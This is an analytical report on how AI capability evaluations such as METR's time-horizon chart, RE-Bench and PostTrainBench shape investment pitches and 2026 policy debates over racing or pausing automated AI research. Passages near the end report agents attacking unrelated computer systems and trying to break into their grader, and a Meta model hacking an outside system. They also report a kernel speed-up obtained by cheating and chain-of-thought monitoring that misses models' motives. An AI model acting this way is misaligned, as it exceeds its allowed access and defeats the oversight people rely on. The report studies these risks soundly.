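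## How investors and start-ups use evaluation results

METR publishes its time horizons for anyone to use, so investors do not have to rely on what developers say about themselves. Investors have used the time-horizon chart to argue for investing in AI in general. Start-ups can run published tests such as RE-Bench on their own products, and they have used RE-Bench and its successors to sell particular systems.

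### Sequoia's arithmetic

In January 2026, the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital told start-up founders in its essay *2026* that artificial general intelligence had arrived. It defined this as "the ability to figure things out" and acknowledged that this was an investor's definition, not a technical one. Sequoia called the performance of agents on long tasks the "one exponential curve to bet on". It based its forecast on METR's estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles about every seven months. It predicted that by 2028 agents would reliably complete tasks that take a human expert a day, by 2034 tasks that take a year, and by 2037 tasks that take a century.

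Anyone can reconstruct the dates from a simple formula:

months needed = 7 × log₂(target length / starting length)

Sequoia started from about half an hour, which is how long it thought agents could "probably work reliably" at the time. An eight-hour day is 16 times as long, so reaching it takes four doublings, or 28 months, which gives a date of May 2028. A working year of 2,000 hours takes about 12 doublings, which gives January 2033, and a working century takes about 18.6, which gives late 2036. Sequoia's dates for the year and the century are slightly later. Counting in calendar hours doesn't remove the difference, because it puts the year in 2034 but the century in 2038, so the firm probably rounded.

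Sequoia gives no success rate, but its half-hour starting point suggests a range. METR put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at 110 minutes in early 2025. At a seven-month doubling time, the best models would have had a 50% horizon of about five hours by January 2026 and reached a full working day within months, not in 2028 as Sequoia forecasts. Half an hour is much closer to the 80% horizon, which is four to six times shorter. On METR's fitted curve, a model with a five-hour 50% horizon succeeds on half-hour tasks roughly 85 to 90% of the time, so "reliably" in Sequoia's forecast seems to mean about one failure in every seven to ten attempts.

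That success rate would be useful for drafting code that somebody checks, but most people would not call an employee with it reliable. Suppose a buyer takes "reliable" to mean succeeding 99 times in 100. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, the steepness β in METR's formula is ln 4 / ln 5, or about 0.86. The 99% horizon is then about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon, or about a minute and a half for a five-hour model. Increasing that to half an hour takes more than four doublings, so each of Sequoia's dates would slip by about two and a half years. The extreme end of a fitted curve is weak evidence, so the true delay could be quite different, but it is unlikely to be negligible.

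Sequoia's growth rate soon looked too slow, because by April 2026 the doubling time had reportedly fallen to three or four months. The table applies this faster rate and the 99% standard separately to Sequoia's half-hour starting point.

| Length of task for a person | Sequoia's date | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 7 months, at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A working day | 2028 | 2028 | 2027 | 2030 |
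| A working year | 2034 | 2033 | 2029 | 2035 |
| A working century | 2037 | 2036 | 2031 | 2039 |

The century row has little to do with anything METR has measured, since a working century is nearly 7,000 times as long as the 30-hour tasks at the top of its original range. Nobody could time a person on such a task, so it is unclear what a century-long horizon would mean. Sequoia's examples of a century of work, 200,000 clinical trials that no one has cross-referenced and every customer support ticket ever filed, don't require one. If each trial takes an hour, the trials do add up to a working century, but many agents with one-hour horizons could get through them in parallel. The essay's most dramatic number mainly supports running many agents at once, which companies could already do.

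Sequoia also seems to have misread METR's measure as an agent's running time, which is a common mistake. By an agent that can "work reliably for ~30 minutes", it apparently means one that runs for half an hour. In the essay's main example, an agent finds a candidate for a job in 31 minutes by searching hundreds of profiles, looking for signs that people are unhappy at work and drafting an email. A human recruiter would probably need much of a day. If Sequoia took its half-hour from examples like this one, its calculation switched from machine time to human time, and the success rate inferred above would not apply.

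In its essay, Sequoia openly told readers that agents still hallucinate, lose context and sometimes go confidently in the wrong direction. But Sequoia is a venture-capital firm, which makes money when start-ups grow, and it wrote the essay to persuade founders to be more ambitious. The essay ends by telling them that the ambitious version of their plans is now realistic. METR's trend was the only quantitative support for that advice.

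### From "half the time" to "reliably"

In April 2026 the New York Times published a long profile of METR, which also ran as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?*. The article used the same word as Sequoia, saying that the length of task an agent could complete "reliably" was doubling about every seven months. METR calculates that trend at 50% success. The newspaper's wording is harder to defend than Sequoia's, because Sequoia's half-hour starting point allowed for a higher success rate. Anthropic has also used "reliably" for METR's trend.

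Describing a 50% success rate as "reliably" barely distorts the growth rate, because Kwa and colleagues found almost the same doubling time at 80% success as at 50%. It is much more misleading about what an agent can do today. If a company gives an agent ten tasks at the limit of its 50% horizon, about five results will be wrong, and somebody has to find them. For some kinds of work, this checking takes nearly as long as doing the tasks, and a reader who sees "reliably" will not plan for it.

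METR's Thomas Kwa, the lead author of the original study, has remarked that the hype around AI strips out the caveats whatever METR does. The treatment of the success rate supports him. It is in METR's definition and in the name of its main measure, the 50% time horizon, yet a venture-capital essay and a careful newspaper article both left it out, even though the newspaper reporter had spent an afternoon with METR's researchers. More footnotes would probably not have helped. Leading with the 80% horizon might have, since careless readers would then have exaggerated by less, but METR can measure a 50% horizon more precisely with the same number of tasks.

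### The chart on Wall Street

The New York Times profile makes the strongest public claims about the chart's financial importance. It described how Wall Street investors, AI researchers and industry watchers studied the chart for signs that the boom was fading or speeding up. According to The Star, OpenAI and Anthropic had fought to outdo each other's scores, and chief executives had radically changed strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford University researcher, called METR's evaluations "hugely influential" and said they had spread well beyond Silicon Valley's AI community. The article suggested that it might be only a slight exaggeration to say the chart was holding up the global stock market.

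METR is an unusual organisation to have that influence. It had about 30 people in a shared office in Berkeley and got most of its money from private philanthropies. AI companies gave it computing credits, but no money, in exchange for help testing their models. It sells nothing to investors. This makes its chart more valuable as advertising than a developer's own chart, because a buyer who would discount Anthropic's figures has less reason to discount METR's.

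The article compares METR's chart with two earlier ones. Gordon Moore, who co-founded the chip-maker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a steady rate, and Mary Meeker, a stock analyst, moved markets in the dot-com years with slides about the growth of the internet. The comparison with Meeker is more useful to a sceptic. Her slides described real growth, but many people who bought internet shares at the height of the boom still lost most of their money, because a technology's growth doesn't show which companies will profit from it or what their shares are worth. Likewise, METR's chart could be entirely accurate even if every AI company is overpriced.

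The article offers little evidence that the chart influences spending. It reports that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips "in hopes of continuing the chart's upward trajectory", but it names no company that built anything, and no investor who bought shares, for that reason. Technology companies were already building data centres on an enormous scale when METR published the chart in March 2025. They already had the same hopes, though they might well have described them differently without the chart.

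METR's statements about automated AI research gave investors a more direct reason to care about its work than the chart did. Its president, Chris Painter, told the newspaper that 2026 was the first year in which it felt as though AI research and development might be automated within the year. Estimates by METR's researchers of the chance that recursive self-improvement would set off an "intelligence explosion" in 2026 ranged from less than 1% to about 10%. Painter and the researchers were warning about an outcome that worries them, but an investor could equally read their statements as a small chance of owning part of the most valuable company in history.

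### Locus and RE-Bench

In November 2025, Intology claimed that Locus had beaten human experts on RE-Bench. The claim depended on the announcement's phrase "given the same resources as humans", but the launch thread didn't include scores, a time limit or the amount of computing used, and referred readers to a blog post for the details. Intology did say in the thread that Locus worked for several days at a time, that its performance rose predictably with more computing, and that the company was hiring.

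An agent that runs for days is hard to compare with humans, because METR's experts worked in eight-hour sittings. Anyone who wants a multi-day human score has to pay for new human attempts or combine several short ones, for example by taking the best of eight. Eight people who each start from nothing will usually get less far than one person who works for eight days, so a combined score understates human performance relative to an agent that works continuously.

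Locus's other headline result was a speed-up of up to 100 times on kernels, the small programs that do the heavy calculation on graphics chips. Intology posted some of these kernels publicly, which made them the easiest part of the launch to check. Sceptics pointed out that only one student appeared to have examined them, and that Intology had not published a paper or disclosed which language model Locus ran on. They also doubted that a laboratory of at most ten people could have used software alone to raise a model from well below human experts on RE-Bench to above them. Another start-up had already reported a hundredfold kernel speed-up that turned out to come from cheating.

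These were good reasons to withhold judgement, though they didn't show that the result was wrong. A small team can find a better scaffold, and later results suggest that Intology did. But at launch, Intology asked customers and potential recruits to believe a very strong claim on little more than its word, and METR's benchmark gave the claim credibility that Intology had not yet earned.

### PostTrainBench: a better-checked claim

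Intology's next major claim, in August 2026, was better supported. It concerned post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* tests whether agents can do this work in ten hours on one H100, an Nvidia chip common in AI training. According to Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench*, the agent gets a small model of one to four billion parameters and must improve it by any method, without starter code or human help. The final score averages results over four starting models and seven benchmarks.

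Locus scored 44.7% with Anthropic's Opus 5 as its underlying model, while Opus 5 alone scored 34.1%. In *Import AI 468*, an issue of his newsletter about AI research, Clark relayed Intology's statement that the benchmark's creators had verified the results and checked them for cheating and contamination (test questions leaking into the training data). This was much stronger evidence than the RE-Bench claim because the test had a fixed budget, its creators did not work for the seller, and the comparison used the same underlying model.

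Anthropic's Fable 5 had the best score without Locus, 41.8%, which was about three points below Intology's. In March the leading score had been 23.2%, from Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Progress from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 added almost 11 points, about as much as Locus added to Opus 5. Software of this kind may be worth paying for, but a customer who waits for the next model could get much of the benefit without it.

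Intology then wrote a variant without the time limit, called PostTrainBench+. Locus used more than 4,000 H100 hours on it and scored 51.6%, compared with 44.3% for Opus 4.8 and 42.7% for the Chinese model GLM 5.2. Intology reported that Locus had beaten the human baseline, which was the official version of the small model Qwen3-1.7B, post-trained by its human developers. Clark noted that the comparison left out Fable 5, which had come closest to Locus on the standard test.

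How much more computing this was depends on how Intology counted. If a single attempt used 4,000 hours, it had 400 times the standard allowance. If Intology spread the hours over the seven benchmarks for one starting model, which would normally take 70 hours, it used about 57 times the standard allowance. Either way the result is an upper bound, which would suit a safety report, but a customer needs to know how much the computing cost.

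The human baseline also has a problem. Intology wrote that Locus's models "collectively" surpassed the official release. The standard test asks an agent to prepare a model for one benchmark at a time, so if the variant works the same way, Locus produced seven specialized models and Intology compared them with one general-purpose assistant. The Qwen team had to preserve the official release's performance on other tasks too. Beating that release on seven chosen tests is a real achievement in automated engineering, but a narrower one than doing the Qwen team's job.

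High Learning Rate's *Locus, Copilot Workloads, Cloudflare Computer, GPT-Live* (2026), a newsletter, gave the result its top rating but asked for unseen test tasks, a full account of the computing used and reproducible recipes before anyone called it recursive improvement. It also linked to evaluation files that Intology had posted online, which gave sceptics more to work with than they had the previous November. According to Clark, Intology also reported that Locus had trained a model that now ran in the products of Bubble, which makes app-building software, with 2.8 times lower error and 105 times lower cost. This claim was likely to matter most to a customer, and Bubble can check the cost part against its own bills without a benchmark.

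Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, read the announcement as a safety finding. If a start-up could raise Opus 5's score by ten points with better software, he argued, then developers were not eliciting their models' full capabilities, and AI systems could do more AI research than people realised. He was using a seller's promotional result as evidence for a warning, the reverse of what had happened to RE-Bench. He has a good point, because safety evaluators who want an upper bound on a model's capabilities should consider what the most motivated vendors can get out of it, if somebody checks the vendors' work.

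### When the vendor writes the test

Intology has also published NanoGPT-Bench, on which it reported that other firms' agents recovered 9.3% of the progress that people had made. Taken at face value, this result is discouraging for automated research and fits awkwardly with Intology's announcement that its own agent had outperformed human experts. But Intology sells research agents, so it benefits commercially from a test on which competing agents do badly.

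A vendor that writes a test chooses the tasks, the budget, the human baseline and when to publish. It can develop its product on similar problems for months before anybody else sees them, and it decides how much elicitation its competitors' agents get. The test can favor the vendor's product even without bad faith, because engineers naturally write tests for the problems they have been thinking about and know how to fix their own system when it gets stuck.

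A vendor's test can still be useful, because start-ups may be the only organisations with both the motive and the computing power to run long experiments, and public tests quickly become too easy as models improve. The 9.3% figure would be more convincing if the other firms had tuned their own agents, or if an independent group had repeated the runs. Scores for competitors deserve more suspicion than scores for the vendor's own system, because a vendor has a strong incentive to find failures in its own system but little incentive to find faults in a rival's set-up.

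Prime Intellect also has something to sell, computing and tools for training models, but its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* compared models made by others. The company ran 18 leading models on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Some of the 153 runs lasted eight days on eight H200 chips, or about 1,500 chip-hours each. Prime Intellect was more frank about its main benchmark than companies are in most product announcements. It said that the field still lacked convincing evaluations of autonomous research, and that it had no strong conviction that methods from this kind of contest would work at larger scale or be used in real model training.

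Prime Intellect also mentions that OpenAI used a track of the same contest in the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, running it on one H100 for less than a day. The speedrun has therefore served as both a public competition and a dangerous capability evaluation. Prime Intellect's longest runs used more than 60 times as many chip-hours as OpenAI's test could have used. If more computing improves results, a developer's safety test could miss an ability that a start-up's customers later find.

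### Three billion dollars for automated research

Between May and December 2026, three start-ups announced about $3 billion in funding to build AI that does AI research. If safety evaluations work as advertising, these announcements should mention them, because no other companies' work is so close to what the evaluations measure.

| Company and round | Valuation | Evidence offered in public |
|---|---|---|
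| Recursive, May 2026: $650 million | $4.65 billion | Founders' records and a theory of self-improving code |
| Mirendil, June 2026: $200 million | $1 billion | Founders' experience and general signs of progress in AI |
| Mirendil, November 2026: $1 billion | $5 billion, according to press reports | A coding model that one researcher trained with agents, and an early product |
| Discovery Loop, December 2026: $1.2 billion | Undisclosed | 5,000 automated "improvement loops" and a claim of tenfold productivity |

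Recursive had the least to show when it raised its money. The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million* (2026) described a company with fewer than 30 employees and no released product. Alphabet's venture arm, GV, was one of its two lead investors. GV's *Recursive Superintelligence* said it invested because "AI is code, and now AI can code", so the self-improvement loop can close, and because the eight founders had done important work at leading laboratories. GV cited no evaluations. It mentioned safety as one of the founders' credentials, pointing to their commitment to it and their earlier work on automated methods for finding flaws in models.

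Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* later reported records on three tests. In a test of training a small language model with little computing power, its system reached the previous best result 1.3 times faster. On a set of 235 kernels, it closed 18% of the remaining gap to the hardware's estimated limit. On the NanoGPT speedrun, it cut the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.5, an improvement of just under 3%.

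By July, Recursive was describing these results in grander terms. Amazon's *Recursive Signs $410 Million Multi-Year Collaboration with AWS to Scale Self-Improving AI* (2026) quoted Recursive's chief executive, Richard Socher, as saying that the company had shown its system could "outperform years of human optimization". On the speedrun, at least, the evidence shows that the system slightly improved a record that people had spent two years lowering. Contestants normally build on the existing record, and if Recursive did so too, most of the achievement in its 77.5 seconds belonged to earlier contestants. The 2.2-second improvement is respectable, because late gains on a heavily optimised record are hard to find. But Socher's statement clearly overclaims from a genuine score, since a reader could easily conclude that the system had done more in a few months than people had in years.

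The $410 million was money Recursive agreed to spend running its research on Amazon's cloud, not an investment in Recursive. It came to nearly two-thirds of what the company had raised in May. Amazon had a reason to repeat the benchmark claims. In the same announcement, an executive at its cloud business said that self-improving AI "creates a compounding demand for compute".

Mirendil raised its first $200 million in June, again without a product (Dina, 2026, *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI*). Its founders, Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta, had left Anthropic the previous December, and they proposed to sell outsiders the kind of research automation that the big laboratories keep for themselves. The venture-capital firm a16z led the round with Kleiner Perkins, and its *Investing in Mirendil* stressed that this was one of the few teams with experience of making the whole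 system work. Hamid (2026), in *Mirendil*, gave Kleiner Perkins's case, which came closer to an argument from capability. He wrote that there were for the first time "real signs of models doing meaningful AI research", not just assisting with it.

METR's chart and Anthropic's disclosures could have encouraged the belief expressed in that sentence. It might equally have come from the founders, who knew Anthropic's research from the inside. Neyshabur had helped lead a team there that was trying to build an AI scientist, and Mehta had started an effort to automate AI research and development. An investor who could question them directly would have had little need for a public chart.

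Mirendil had results to show when it raised another $1 billion in November. Mirendil (2026) announced that one researcher working with AI agents had trained a coding model from scratch in three and a half months, using less than $10 million in computing. It had also begun a private trial of Lor, which runs hundreds of agents for days at a time. The announcement mentioned no safety evaluation. *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) added that the agents wrote over 99% of the code, by the company's account, while the researcher chose which ideas to pursue and which results to trust. The new model came second of five at predicting code in Mirendil's own test, which did not measure whether it could fix working software.

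Mirendil's demonstration resembles a dangerous capability evaluation more than any benchmark in these announcements. One person with agents did a job that usually takes a team, which is close to what OpenAI's safety thresholds are meant to detect. The demonstration had no comparison, so nobody knows how long the same researcher would have taken with fewer or weaker agents, or how much the researcher's skill contributed. It is still more persuasive to an investor than a RE-Bench score, because it produced a model that people can use.

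Discovery Loop raised the most money on the least specific evidence. Its founders, Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals, had all been senior figures in Google's AI work. In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) wrote that the company had run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops and that, "based on various metrics", its people were at least ten times as productive as any he had seen elsewhere. He did not name the metrics, say how much a loop improved anything, or cite any benchmark or safety evaluation.

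The timing suggests that the founders attracted investors more than even this evidence did. *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted an August press report that the company, founded that month, was in talks to raise about $1 billion at a valuation of around $10 billion. Investors were therefore discussing close to the final sum before the company could have had many results to show them. The backers included Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known scientists to warn that AI could escape human control. Fear of a technology evidently does not stop people from investing in it, although Hinton may have had other reasons, such as trust in former colleagues.

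### What would show that the scores moved money

Public announcements are an incomplete record of how investors decide. Partners at a venture-capital firm also see private demonstrations and financial plans, and every one of these companies could have shown them METR's chart. The announcements do show which arguments the firms thought worth repeating in public. The firms preferred famous founders, a simple theory and the companies' own demonstrations to any safety test. None of the full announcements from GV, Mirendil and Discovery Loop mentions a METR score, which would be odd if one had been decisive.

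Evaluations could have influenced investors less directly, by making automated research seem plausible enough that investors no longer needed persuading. Sequoia's essay promotes this kind of belief. But by 2026 investors could also have come to believe this by using coding agents or watching AI developers' revenue grow.

Some investors also had reasons to invest regardless of the scores. Nvidia and AMD, which make AI chips, backed Recursive, and The Next Web suggested that the two companies saw self-improvement as a near-term source of customers for computing. Google invested in Mirendil, which has a multi-year agreement to use Google's chips. Such a supplier gets part of its investment back as sales and can profit even if the research agents disappoint.

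An event study could separate the chart's effect from these other influences. It compares how share prices move in the hours or days after a piece of news with how they would normally have moved. METR's ordinary updates are poorly suited to this because they tend to follow the release of a new model, and prices may be responding to the model. Its January 2026 revision would be a better test because it changed the estimates for 14 existing models while the models themselves stayed the same. If the shares of chip-makers and cloud companies moved unusually afterwards, the chart would be the most likely reason. But most of the changes were within the earlier margins of error, so the absence of a response would not prove that investors ignore METR.

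That method doesn't work for private companies such as Mirendil and Discovery Loop, because their shares don't trade every day. A survey could ask their investors what persuaded them, but few would admit to investing because they misread a chart. It would be more informative to give professional investors pitches that are identical except that some include an evaluation score. This would show whether a score can change an investor's offer, and how much of the effect remains when the pitch also includes the success rate.

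## Policy statements and decisions: arguments for speed and for restraint

Investors have mostly treated automated AI research as a promise of growth. In policy debates, people use the same evidence to support opposite recommendations. Some argue that the leading company or country must not slow down, because whoever automates research first may stay ahead permanently. Others argue that the leaders should all slow down together, because the process could move too fast for humans to control.

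### The argument that a small lead becomes decisive

The case for speed has four premises:

1. AI systems already do a growing part of AI research.
2. Research automation compounds, because better systems do better research and so produce their successors faster.
3. A small lead therefore grows until nobody can catch up, and brings economic or military dominance.
4. It would be much worse if a particular rival had that lead.

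The conclusion is that the leader must not slow down, and often that it should hold the rival back as well.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of the argument for speed in his essay series "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. He predicted that a company running many millions of automated researchers could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He thought the resulting superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, so the United States had to stay ahead of China. He also wanted the lead for safety, because a country that was comfortably ahead could slow down at the most dangerous stage without being overtaken.

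Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more cautious version of the argument in a January 2025 essay on the Chinese company DeepSeek and American export controls. He wrote that if the controls kept enough advanced chips out of China, only the United States and its allies would have the best models, at least for a while. He added that because AI systems can help build smarter ones, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

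Government and think-tank papers rely less on compounding. In February 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute, listed the sudden arrival of a decisive weapon among five hard security problems that very advanced AI might cause. They treated it as uncertain and also listed the instability that a race could cause. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that "the AI race is America's to win". It cited the benefits of having the largest AI industry and setting the world's standards, which would be reasons to hurry even if AI never did any research.

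Aschenbrenner wrote before METR published RE-Bench in November 2024 and its time-horizon chart in March 2025. He extrapolated mainly from growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms. Amodei's export-control essay also came before the chart. Later evaluations may have made the argument for racing more persuasive, but Aschenbrenner and Amodei had already worked it out without them.

Evaluations, company records, and METR's estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic now support the claim that AI does a growing part of AI research.

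There is much less evidence for compounding. If one round of improvement takes 12 months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, any number of rounds would fit into 24 months. If each round instead takes a fifth longer than the last, because the easy gains are gone, five rounds take more than seven years. A high score on RE-Bench shows that a model can do certain research tasks, but not whether the rounds are getting shorter. A single twofold speed-up could occur in either case.

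The claim that a small lead becomes decisive is almost entirely conjecture. Suppose two developers are three months apart, and the length of task their agents can do doubles every seven months. The leader's agents can then handle tasks about 1.35 times as long as the follower's. If both developers speed up to a doubling every three and a half months, the ratio rises to about 1.8, so the same lead gives a larger advantage. But the follower is still only three months behind. To extend its lead, the leader has to speed up while the follower does not, and keep its methods secret.

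Amodei has since given a reason to doubt that this is happening among American companies. In September 2026 he wrote that recursive self-improvement was beginning "across the industry" (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei, 2026). If all the leading companies get the same acceleration at about the same time, none of them will gain a lead over the others. They could still gain one over Chinese developers if export controls leave those developers short of computing power.

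The argument for racing to be first rests on a political judgement about which government or company would abuse a decisive lead, and no test of an AI model can settle that. It also assumes that the winner can control what it has built, though its supporters seldom state this. Anyone who doubts that the winner would have this control has much less reason to want to be first.

### The call for a conditional pause

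In June 2026, Anthropic published figures on its automated research in *When AI builds itself*. In the same post, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark warned that small misalignments in today's models could compound as models build their successors. They wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development so that safety research and public institutions could catch up.

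Anthropic wrote that a pause would require several well-resourced laboratories, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions, and that each would need to be able to verify that the others had stopped. The parties would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. The company expected to join such a system if it existed.

The argument for speed is also the reason for these conditions. Favaro and Clark wrote that the incentive to cheat would be enormous, because "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". The more strongly someone believes a small lead becomes decisive, the more valuable a pause looks and the more tempting it is to break one. Cheating would also be hard to detect, since a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. Favaro and Clark cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as a sign that verification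 can work, but noted that such verification systems took decades to build.

A sceptic could fairly say that the offer commits Anthropic to little. The company would have to stop only if its main competitors did too, and Nolan thought a coordinated pause unlikely with share offerings coming up at three of the main laboratories. But Anthropic also promised to do research on verification, which takes resources and which outsiders can check.

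In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Later that month, more than 1,200 people working at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help build a plan for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

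Amodei joined the call in September, for two reasons. One was automated research. He said AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its next generation. The other was an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to break into the software that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over much of the internet.

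Amodei proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, but the other two depend on other companies and governments.

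By November, Amodei was calling a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei, 2026). He instead wanted legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and he wanted to keep export controls on China. He therefore accepts the argument for speed when he considers China, because of the danger of losing the lead, and the argument for restraint when he considers other American companies, because of the danger of losing control.

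Amodei also acknowledged a tension in Anthropic's strategy. A leading company can pull its rivals towards better safety practices, but he said that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

Critics noted that Anthropic would benefit from a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when he called for slowing it. Karpf was willing to assume that the concern was genuine, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. How much a slowdown would favour Anthropic depends on its form. Limiting the rate of progress preserves the gaps between companies, which favours the leader, while a ceiling on capability stops the leader first and lets the others catch up. Altman and Elon Musk both welcomed Amodei's essay, so two of his rivals apparently did not see it as an attempt to put them at a disadvantage.

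### OpenAI's proposed limits and Kaplan's reply

OpenAI proposed something closer to a ceiling. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record on a measure called perplexity and suggested that laboratories use it to set common limits. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from huge amounts of writing:

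loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | preceding tokens)

perplexity = e^loss

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and N is the number of tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

Pachocki admitted that publishing the figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but wrote that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this disadvantage (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

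Eight days later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned the idea into two principles. First, there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Second, developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had instead emphasized in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would be risky and difficult and might require a global surveillance regime.

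The new proposal lacks most of what it would need to work as a limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI did publish data that a real limit would need. But the company has not given up any planned model for the proposal, and Altman and Brockman called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

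They suggested that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is hard to establish. OpenAI relies partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) mentions research showing that this text does not always accurately describe the model's motives. Pachocki said that OpenAI had designed its training to reduce this risk.

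Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that such a measure was meant to avoid "recursive self-improvement without human oversight", and that loss alone would not be enough.

His main objection was that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his figures for four older OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 compared with 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

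Kaplan also thought the measure was easy to game, since a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. He expected companies facing a limit on pretraining to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considered more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic had evidence that faulty reinforcement-learning environments had contributed to some recent incidents.

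He proposed to track three things alongside loss: a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Research acceleration would become a shared industry measure instead of a threshold in each company's own policy. Research acceleration is the right thing to measure, but developers can't yet measure it well enough to enforce a limit. In August, Anthropic could not rule out that it had already passed its own threshold.

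The exchange was about slowing down, but it also worked as advertising because it showed readers that Anthropic had something much better on the way. Kaplan's charts included three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) called them "super-strong internal models" in its headline and reported that the November model was well ahead of Fable 5.2, the company's best released model.

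机器之心 also reported a statement by Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ calculations to train. This weakens the case for a simpler kind of limit, a cap on the computation used in a training run, because a cap at that level would not have blocked any of these models.

### What the companies did, and the reasons they gave

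| Date in 2026 | Decision | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic drops its promise not to train without assured safeguards | Rivals' conduct |
| July | OpenAI suspends access to an internal model | Incidents that its tests had not predicted |
| August | OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks | An incident, and a possible Critical rating for cyberattacks |
| September | OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models | An incident |
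| September | Chatbot subscribers sue four AI companies | Rivals' conduct: their leaders' support for slowing down |

Anthropic's February decision is the clearest case of competition changing a safety policy. Kaplan defended dropping the training promise by arguing that rivals would press ahead anyway. According to Nolan, the company instead promised to be transparent and to match its rivals' safety efforts. A promise to match rivals is weaker because it requires less of Anthropic whenever they do less.

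To support this, Kaplan needed only the claim that a lone pause is futile, which would be true even if research automation never compounded and no lead ever became permanent. This argument is more modest than the decisive-lead argument, and evaluations have little bearing on it.

OpenAI's first pause of the summer came after a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use, according to the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The existing pre-release evaluations had missed these failures, so OpenAI suspended access first and then built new tests from what it had learned.

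OpenAI's August pause had more than one cause. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that OpenAI's upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It added that rapid progress in OpenAI's internal research had made the work more urgent. The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. This is good evidence that a dangerous capability evaluation can restrain a developer, but the evaluation measured hacking, and OpenAI cited no score for AI research.

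The new safeguards also needed computing power to run. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it monitored. At that rate, a fixed number of chips can do about 17% less work.

The Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) describes how a model Meta was developing hacked an outside system after a testing company misconfigured its environment. Meanwhile, members of Congress were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

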